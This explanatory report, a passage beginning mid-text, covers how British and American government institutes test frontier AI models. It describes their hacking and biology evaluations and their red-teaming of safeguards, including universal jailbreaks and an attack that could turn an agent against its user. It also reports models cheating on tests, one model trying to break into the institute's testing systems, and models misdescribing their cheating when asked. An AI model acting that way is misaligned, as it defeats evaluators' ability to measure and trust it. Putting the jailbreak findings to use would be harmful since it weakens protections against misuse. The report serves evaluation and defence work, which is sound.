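They group these kinds of access into three levels. The first includes queries, reduced-safeguard versions, the model's reasoning and at least 20 working days. They consider this level the minimum under the EU's code of practice, but the code requires only "appropriate" access, so a company could interpret the requirement differently. The second level adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses, and they think companies could offer it today. The third adds access to the model's internals.

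Governments' access is uneven on this scale. UK AISI and CAISI have received second-level information about classifiers, but UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far short of the first level. Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public information, so they may have missed better access that some testers had.

### The tested model and the released model

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so outside testers have to choose between having more time and testing a model closer to the final one. An early checkpoint gives them weeks to work, but the company may go on to train it to refuse more, use tools better or follow instructions more closely. A late checkpoint is nearly the final product but may arrive only days before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within 20 working days, a model can change so much that the results no longer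 apply to the version the public gets.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its 2026 system cards on the final checkpoint. It says outside evaluators test "different iterations" of a model, which could include earlier ones. For its own assessments of catastrophic risk, the company generally tests several checkpoints and looks at the trend as well as the last result. Government testers could similarly run their full set of tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat a small selection on the final one. If the scores matched, the early results would probably still apply.

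A model can behave differently even when its weights are the same. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than through the API that software developers use. A government tester using the API would see the worse behaviour. The protections can also change after launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and had a new classifier for it by the end of the month.

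### Computing costs, secure rooms and clearances

Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, especially when testers let it work for hours and make many attempts. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" for US government testing and research, but gave no figure. It also promised technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. NIST's announcement of CAISI's new agreements does not specify who pays.

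Free computing from the developer lets a small public office run thorough tests, but it also lets the developer influence how thorough they are. The developer's staff can fix a faulty connection in minutes, which matters a good deal in a short test, but they might also learn what the government's confidential tests look like. Testing on the developer's servers carries the same risk, because the developer could in principle record every question.

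A realistic test of nuclear knowledge might contain secrets, which is one reason CAISI's agreements allow for classified environments. Experts from other agencies advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST has not explained whether developers put a copy of the model on government computers for classified tests or whether officials use a secured part of the developer's own system. Security clearances would also limit what the company learns, since engineers without one could presumably be told that their model had exceeded a limit but not see the task that showed it.

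For ordinary tests, Charnock and colleagues recommend the simpler protections of non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each tester opened. The American framework's confidentiality terms are unpublished.

### Who may publish

The developer often publishes test results first. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from UK AISI's hacking tests, and an earlier Anthropic system card covers UK AISI's work and a biological red-teaming exercise with CAISI. UK AISI also publishes some findings itself, as it did with Astra. CAISI's May announcement does not specify whether a developer can delay or edit what CAISI publishes.

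When a system card leaves out a government tester, it is hard to tell why. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on UK AISI, and readers know the reason only because journalists reported that Anthropic had declined the test. Without those reports, readers might have thought that the institute had found nothing, or had found something it could not publish.

Less information is available about the American process. For instance, it is unclear who in the government sees CAISI's findings. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The article uses a new name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

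### An invented 30-day test

This invented example shows where the time in a test goes. A government team has 30 days with a model and wants to measure its hacking ability. It gives the model 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each and two hours per attempt. The 400 attempts take 800 hours in total, or 40 hours with 20 running in parallel.

Then people have to read the transcripts. An automatic score shows whether the model retrieved the flag, but not whether it failed because a tool broke or succeeded by finding the answer in a file that someone forgot to delete. At 30 minutes each, the 400 transcripts take 200 hours to read, so four reviewers who each read six hours a day need nine working days.

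| Days | Work in the invented test |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Connect to the model, repair tools and try a few tasks |
| 4–5 | Run 400 attempts on an early checkpoint |
| 8–18 | Read all 400 transcripts |
| 19–20 | Repeat the 400 attempts on a near-final checkpoint |
| 22–24 | Read 144 of the new transcripts |
| 25–30 | Write the report and send it to the developer |

The second round brings the total to 800 transcripts, which require 400 person-hours of reading but only 80 hours of computing. The team runs out of time after reading about a third of the new transcripts. Doubling the computing power would save about a day in each round, while doubling the number of reviewers would save four working days in the first round alone. Good reviewers are scarce because they need to understand both hacking and AI.

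AI can do some of the reading. ExploitGym, a public hacking benchmark that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, uses an AI agent to check that each successful attack exploited the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, though, Mythos 5.1 judged its own attacks. A government team would want a different judge, and people would still have to read enough transcripts to know how often that judge was wrong.

The hypothetical test is small by current standards. Anthropic's run of another benchmark, ExploitBench, involved 410 attempts. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, so one two-hour attempt at each could take up to 1,738 model-hours. Biology, safeguards and the model's own tendencies would need separate tests.

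### How long testers really get

UK AISI's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have been enough for the invented test. In five working days, the four reviewers could read at most 240 of the first 400 transcripts, even if they spent no time on setup or writing a report. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they rely on existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. UK AISI did build a new test for Astra, but it ran out of time for some of its other work.

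The EU's code treats at least 20 working days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. The American order allows up to 30 days. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. CAISI's usual window is unknown because NIST did not include one in its announcement. UK AISI's ideal testing sequence from 2024 includes weeks of follow-up by outside experts, so it could take more than 30 days.

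Testers can also lose time when another government tests a model first. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from UK AISI until American testing was complete. The administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If American testing lasts until just before a launch, UK AISI has no time to test the model before release.

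A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested Astra before its release on September 3, so either the Americans finished testing it early or the policy had exceptions. Since the administration dropped the request in October, developers have been free to give both governments a model at the same time.

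## How do government testers measure dangerous abilities?

In a capability evaluation, testers choose a possible harm, such as a criminal using a model to take over a company's network, and score the model on tasks related to it. The basic method has changed little since late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2024, models failed most hacking tasks meant for people with a year or more of professional experience, but by spring 2026 one could take over a simulated company network without help.

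### From a fear to a score

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI (now called CAISI) and UK AISI, lists four methods. The testers asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and red-teamed its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) documented the next month's test of o1 more fully, so that test is a better guide to how the parts of an evaluation fit together.

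UK AISI started with a harm, hacking, and divided it into nine skills, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network. It then collected 47 challenges that each tested one or more of these skills. Fifteen came from a public competition. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly so that the answers would not be in a model's training data. The exercise left out three of the nine skills, including tricking people into giving access, so the scores covered only part of what an attacker does.

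Experts then rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. An "apprentice" task calls for one to three years of professional experience, a "practitioner" task for three to ten, and an "expert" task for a veteran's knowledge. The top level is the skill of a well-resourced state's hackers, but UK AISI had no tasks at that level because such a team's abilities are hard to test automatically.

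Testers also need something to compare a score with. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and roughly measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Both institutes also ran older models on the same tasks. If a new model can do only what public models have done for months, releasing it probably gives attackers little they don't already have.

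Testers next work on elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do, because models can fail for mundane reasons. A model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that lets it act. The software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated machine and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finds the flag or reaches its limit, which was 100 messages in the American test.

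The early version of o1 often had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which could have looked like not knowing how to hack. The testers tried it on separate practice tasks, changed the instructions and added ways to recover from errors. After a full run, they fixed more problems and ran everything again.

Elicitation can also mean removing obstacles that an ordinary customer would face. Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during UK AISI's tests of seven models. For those tests, UK AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to give the models the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

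Models respond differently each time, so testers repeat the tasks. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each Cybench challenge. It succeeded in 34.5% of all attempts and solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%) at least once. The two percentages are fairly close because o1 solved most of those 18 every time.

Finally, testers can compare the score with a threshold. Suppose US AISI had decided in advance to worry about any model that could solve 40% of such challenges. At 45%, o1 would have exceeded the threshold, but the estimate had a standard error of 8 points, so its true ability could easily have been below 40%. The institutes did not publish a threshold for o1. They compared it with older models, the best of which solved 35%, and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was fit for release. The US threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders cannot compare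 a model's score with it.

Small differences between scores often mean little. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the 40 American challenges in the November report and 35% in the December one, a difference of one challenge.

### How attempts, tools and computing time change a score

In a hypothetical test of ten hacking tasks, a model always solves two, has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of another four, and always runs out of computing time on the last four. With ten attempts per task, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving a given 20% task at least once.

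| Invented set-up | Average score on one attempt | Average share of tasks solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 28% | 56% |
| A missing tool makes one of the two easy tasks impossible | 18% | 46% |
| More computing time gives a 50% chance at two of the last four tasks | 38% | 76% |

Every row describes the same model. An attacker who can tell whether a break-in worked can try again, so the right-hand column is usually a better measure of the danger. The left-hand column matters more when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

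Computing time has become the biggest problem of the three. Testers usually limit it by the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a higher limit mostly wasted money. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular and published in March 2026, showed that newer models do benefit from a higher limit. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

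A 50-million-token limit is still affordable, at about $10 for an average run. Irregular suggests choosing a limit by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. As the limit increases, this figure falls at first because the model finishes more tasks, then rises because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but a tester trying to find the most a model can do may need a higher limit.

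The limit also affects a popular measure of progress, the *time horizon*. This is the longest task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. In later work, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. The institute now wants evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different limits. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit tested, the score there is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

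More computing time does not always help. Every model that UK AISI tried on a healthcare benchmark stopped improving within its usual limit. The gains seem to be largest where a model can check its own work. Hacking is unusually easy to check because the model can see whether its attack on a test server worked.

### Single hacking challenges

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, on both separate challenges and simulated networks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

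The 73% probably rests on a small number of tasks. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its full suite has 96 tasks, 70 of which it uses for comparisons over time. Of those 70, 18 are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and only eight for experts.

By May the suite was too easy for the best models. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon.

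UK AISI can be more confident that progress is fast than about its exact rate. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. But UK AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and the longest tasks had the fewest timings.

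### Taking over a network in 32 steps

A single challenge tests one skill, while a real attack combines dozens of steps. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, UK AISI uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with weaknesses placed along a route. Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

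UK AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. The number of complete takeovers shows how quickly things changed in spring 2026:

| Model | The Last Ones, ten attempts | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 3 of 10 attempts |

The average number of steps completed shows partial progress that a count of full takeovers misses. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, half of the attack, without ever completing a full takeover.

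The two Mythos checkpoints illustrate the timing problem testers face before a launch. UK AISI ran its pre-release tests on the earlier one, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies the stronger one as the version Anthropic gave to selected partners. With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six takeovers could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss, because no model had managed it before. UK AISI's pre-release result probably understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic's partners received.

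Failures on a range can also mislead. The earlier checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so testers learned almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

These networks have no security team and little of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. UK AISI is building ranges with active defences, partly because the undefended ones are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

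### Flaws in real software

Testers can also use real programs with known flaws. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The test gives the model a description of each flaw and measures how far it gets in turning the flaw into an attack. Crashing the program is a low level, and making it run any code the attacker chooses is the highest. Partial credit separates models that get most of the way from models that can't begin, which would both score zero if the test recorded only complete attacks.

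This measures *exploitation*, which is different from *discovery*, or finding an unknown flaw. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and found good support for only one of these two claims.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including UK AISI's challenges and ranges, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found two reasons why some commentators had thought the two models were equally good. Some testers had used a weaker early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

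A model's ability to discover flaws is harder to judge because no public benchmark for it was still difficult enough. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. It was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. The increase suggests that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

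The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, however, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

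Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves people checking the results a lot of time. This seems the fairest reading, although curl has been inspected so heavily that it may have had few flaws left for any model to find.

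Mythos Preview is no longer the most capable model of its family. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 to be modestly better still.

### Checking how the model succeeded

Models sometimes get the flag without doing the hacking, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking the software that runs the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some hacking tests. GPT-5.4 tried most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

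In one case, UK AISI mistakenly set a task that was impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into the institute's own testing systems. It failed, but set off a security alert.

UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Staff also read transcripts by hand for the capability results the institute publishes. The institute believes that no undetected cheating has raised those scores, but it cannot prove that. Asking the models whether they cheated is not enough, because their answers often failed to disclose the cheating or described it as allowed.

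In the o1 evaluation, hacking experts from the NSA and CISA also reviewed transcripts. They judged how realistic the challenges were, which automatic scoring could not measure.

### Biology and chemistry

Biological test results are harder to interpret than hacking scores. Testers can let a model attack a fake company, but they cannot let it make a real pathogen, so they have to test safer parts of the process and infer whether it could do the rest.

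Knowledge tests are the simplest method. US AISI gave o1 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research problems, such as reading a table in a scientific paper or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Experts with PhD-level training had answered the same questions. When allowed one answer per question, o1 was about as good as the experts at reading tables and worse in the other four categories tested.

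The test set-up affected these scores too. The human experts had been able to use software for questions about DNA sequences, so US AISI gave o1 similar tools. Its score on those questions rose to nearly the experts' level. The institute also rewrote some questions without the multiple-choice options, and scores mostly fell, which suggests that models had been getting some answers by ruling out the wrong ones. Open questions are also harder to grade automatically. For example, the automatic grader marked o1 wrong for answering 380 when the correct number was 379.

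Planning tasks come closer to real work. A model may have to write a laboratory procedure, or explain why an experiment failed and how to fix it. These tasks often have no single right answer, so someone with laboratory experience has to help design the grading and check the results. For question-and-answer tests in 2024, another AI model usually did the first grading and a person who knew the answers checked it.

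Models have since outperformed PhD-level experts on open questions, on writing procedures and on solving laboratory problems, according to the AI Security Institute's first report on trends in frontier AI. Once models outperform experts, another high score gives testers little new information. US AISI had already recommended a different kind of study, in which people attempt practical laboratory work with and without a model's help. These studies can reveal obstacles that don't show up in written answers, such as a beginner's poor technique, but they are slow and hard to fit into the weeks before a release.

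Testers have also begun to look at AI systems built specifically for biology. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether coding agents could re-create such systems from limited published information. If agents can, restricting access to the originals may offer less protection.

UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings from either of the 2024 tests. Detailed results would show a would-be attacker which model to ask and which steps still need an expert. Keeping them private also protects the questions for the next test, but it means outsiders have to trust the institute's summary. They can debate the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but they have no comparable description of the institute's biology tests. Tests of models' nuclear abilities, some of which require classified knowledge, are even more secret.

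### Chinese models that were already public

CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models show how it combines many tests into one comparison. CAISI tested these models after their public release, so it didn't need an agreement with their developers.

The early reports covered much more than dangerous abilities. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and popularity, and examined censorship. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable model from China at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

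In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's hacking tests gave different results. On its separate hacking challenges, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. The estimated gap in months between two countries' models therefore depends heavily on which tests are used.

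The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the model became available and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. To compare models' maximum abilities, the testers used versions of the American closed models with their outer safeguards turned off.

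CAISI uses a method based on the statistics of school exams to combine results from many tasks into one ability score, adjusting for each task's difficulty. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The method works best with many different tasks. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

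Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%, and both were well behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither model ever got a program to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in the test.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. For an open-weight model, that single success may matter more than the average, because anyone with the weights can keep trying, and attempts can be very cheap. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about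 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

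## How do government testers check a model's safeguards?

In a safeguard test, the testers leave the model's safeguards on and try to get past them, to find out whether a determined user could use an ability that the developer has tried to block. By contrast, when CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models, they used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards turned off.

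A model can get very different results in tests of its abilities and tests of its safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same underlying hacking ability. Fable's extra safeguards only restrict access to that ability, and they stop mattering if someone finds a reliable way past them. A much weaker model might have poor safeguards and still be fairly harmless, because it can give little dangerous help.

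UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers start by writing down what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. For example, a developer whose usage policy forbids cyberattacks might claim that its safeguards will prevent a certain kind of attacker from using the model to carry one out. The developer then lists its safeguards, collects evidence that they work (some of it from outsiders), plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. Testers need the written claim to interpret what they find. If a developer claimed only that its safeguards would stop amateurs, a team of specialists getting through after a week doesn't disprove that claim.

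### Several layers, each with gaps

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, combine several layers of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a classifier monitors the internal activity of the two larger models as they write. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. This is in addition to trained refusals and a two-stage scan of every conversation, like Astra's. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger these checks, and it gives vetted researchers a more permissive version.

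In UK AISI's terms, *system safeguards* are the protections inside the product, *access safeguards* keep dangerous people from using it, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other two kinds working as new jailbreaks appear.

Layers of safeguards help because serious misuse usually takes many steps. OpenAI expects real hacking to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so finding a new jailbreak for each one would soon become very laborious. Testers therefore look mainly for a *universal jailbreak*, which works on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each.

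Even several layers together miss some harmful requests. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology but only 80.6% of the dangerous hacking. A stricter setting would catch more but, as with Fable 5, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful:

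| Invented setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones | 200 | 9,990 |
| Catches 95% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 50 | 49,950 |

The stricter setting stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones. Many of the people whose requests it blocks would be defending computers.

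This trade-off is especially difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders make similar requests. After Fable 5's return in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it uses to sort such requests. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the "prohibited" category, such as ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. They also block "high-risk dual use" work, such as breaking into a company's network at its own request, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning systems open to the public. Anthropic would like to allow most of this work but blocks a large share as a *safety margin*. Ordinary debugging and reading security logs are "benign", and the classifiers should allow them.

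If a classifier has a wide safety margin, a jailbreak can get past it and yield only help that was probably harmless. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

A tester who looks at only one layer of safeguards in one subject could also easily misjudge the whole, because one layer can get weaker while another gets stronger. In tests of the model's trained refusals in biology, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe answers to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. In hacking, OpenAI made the full set of safeguards much stricter, and they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before.

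### The joint work of 2025

The best-documented government safeguard tests are those that CAISI and UK AISI carried out with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Both companies described the work on September 12. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and a similar post by UK AISI confirmed it in a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' accounts. Nearly all the detail therefore comes from the companies, which had an interest in showing that the arrangement worked.

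CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

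At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers. It then developed an attack that worked about half the time and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI was testing whether an outsider could turn the product against its user, whereas most safeguard tests treat the user as the attacker.

UK AISI did that kind of test on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute:

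- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- helpful-only models
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- test set-ups in which it had switched off particular protections, including account bans

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent.

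OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing the product's engineering, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI also tested the product end to end and found configuration errors that let harmful material bypass moderation entirely. Testing the model or a classifier alone would probably have missed these errors. OpenAI did not publish how long the fixes to its biological safeguards took.

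According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of testing. UK AISI's experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for jailbreaks and block harmful exchanges. The tests took place before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes received classifier scores, design details, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and examples of requests that the classifiers should block. At the busiest times, the teams were in contact every day.

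The testers found several universal jailbreaks and some narrower weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of these and used others to improve detection. One universal jailbreak revealed a more basic problem, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. That change may be the most valuable result of the joint work, since a patch stops one attack but not similar ones. Anthropic was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published. It didn't say how many weaknesses there were in total or how long repairs took, so readers can't compare its record with OpenAI's.

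### Expert hours

According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as they would have without safeguards. Since every system would fail a pass-or-fail test, the institute also measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak.

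In one comparison, it tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later one required experts to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

Safeguards against other kinds of misuse have improved much more slowly than those for biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, by UK AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, where the range of requests to block is also narrower, which makes it easier to block them without annoying ordinary users. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how well models answered difficult science questions and how well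 they resisted attack.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because users can easily remove trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked well for open-weight models that deal with proteins, but that further training might undo it.

Expert hours are a useful but rough measure, because the result depends on who does the testing, what they know about the system and how lucky they are. UK AISI's staff often have inside information and no risk of being banned, so an outsider would usually need longer, and a beginner much longer. But thousands of outsiders can try for months, and only one has to succeed and publish the method. Getting a model to comply also doesn't prove that its answer is correct or that a beginner could use it.

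To decide whether safeguards that take hours to break are strong enough, a developer has to estimate how attackers would respond to the extra work. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, describes a method for this developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. In its example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort each safeguard demands from an attacker and combines the results. It then adds estimates of what the model could help people do and who might try, and calculates how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. If the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer can release the model. After release, it watches for new jailbreaks and recalculates the risk.

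The weakest part of this calculation is probably the estimate of how attackers behave, because testers can time their own experts but can't observe how many criminals would give up after an hour.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-turn requests in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the public result applies to an earlier version.

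UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a flaw and developing an attack on it, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

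These results are sobering because OpenAI had already searched hard for such jailbreaks. Its automated search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark when using the best jailbreak from that search, compared with 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected performance. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10% of the tasks at first and none after repairs. The zero applies only to that known jailbreak, and UK AISI's experts kept finding others.

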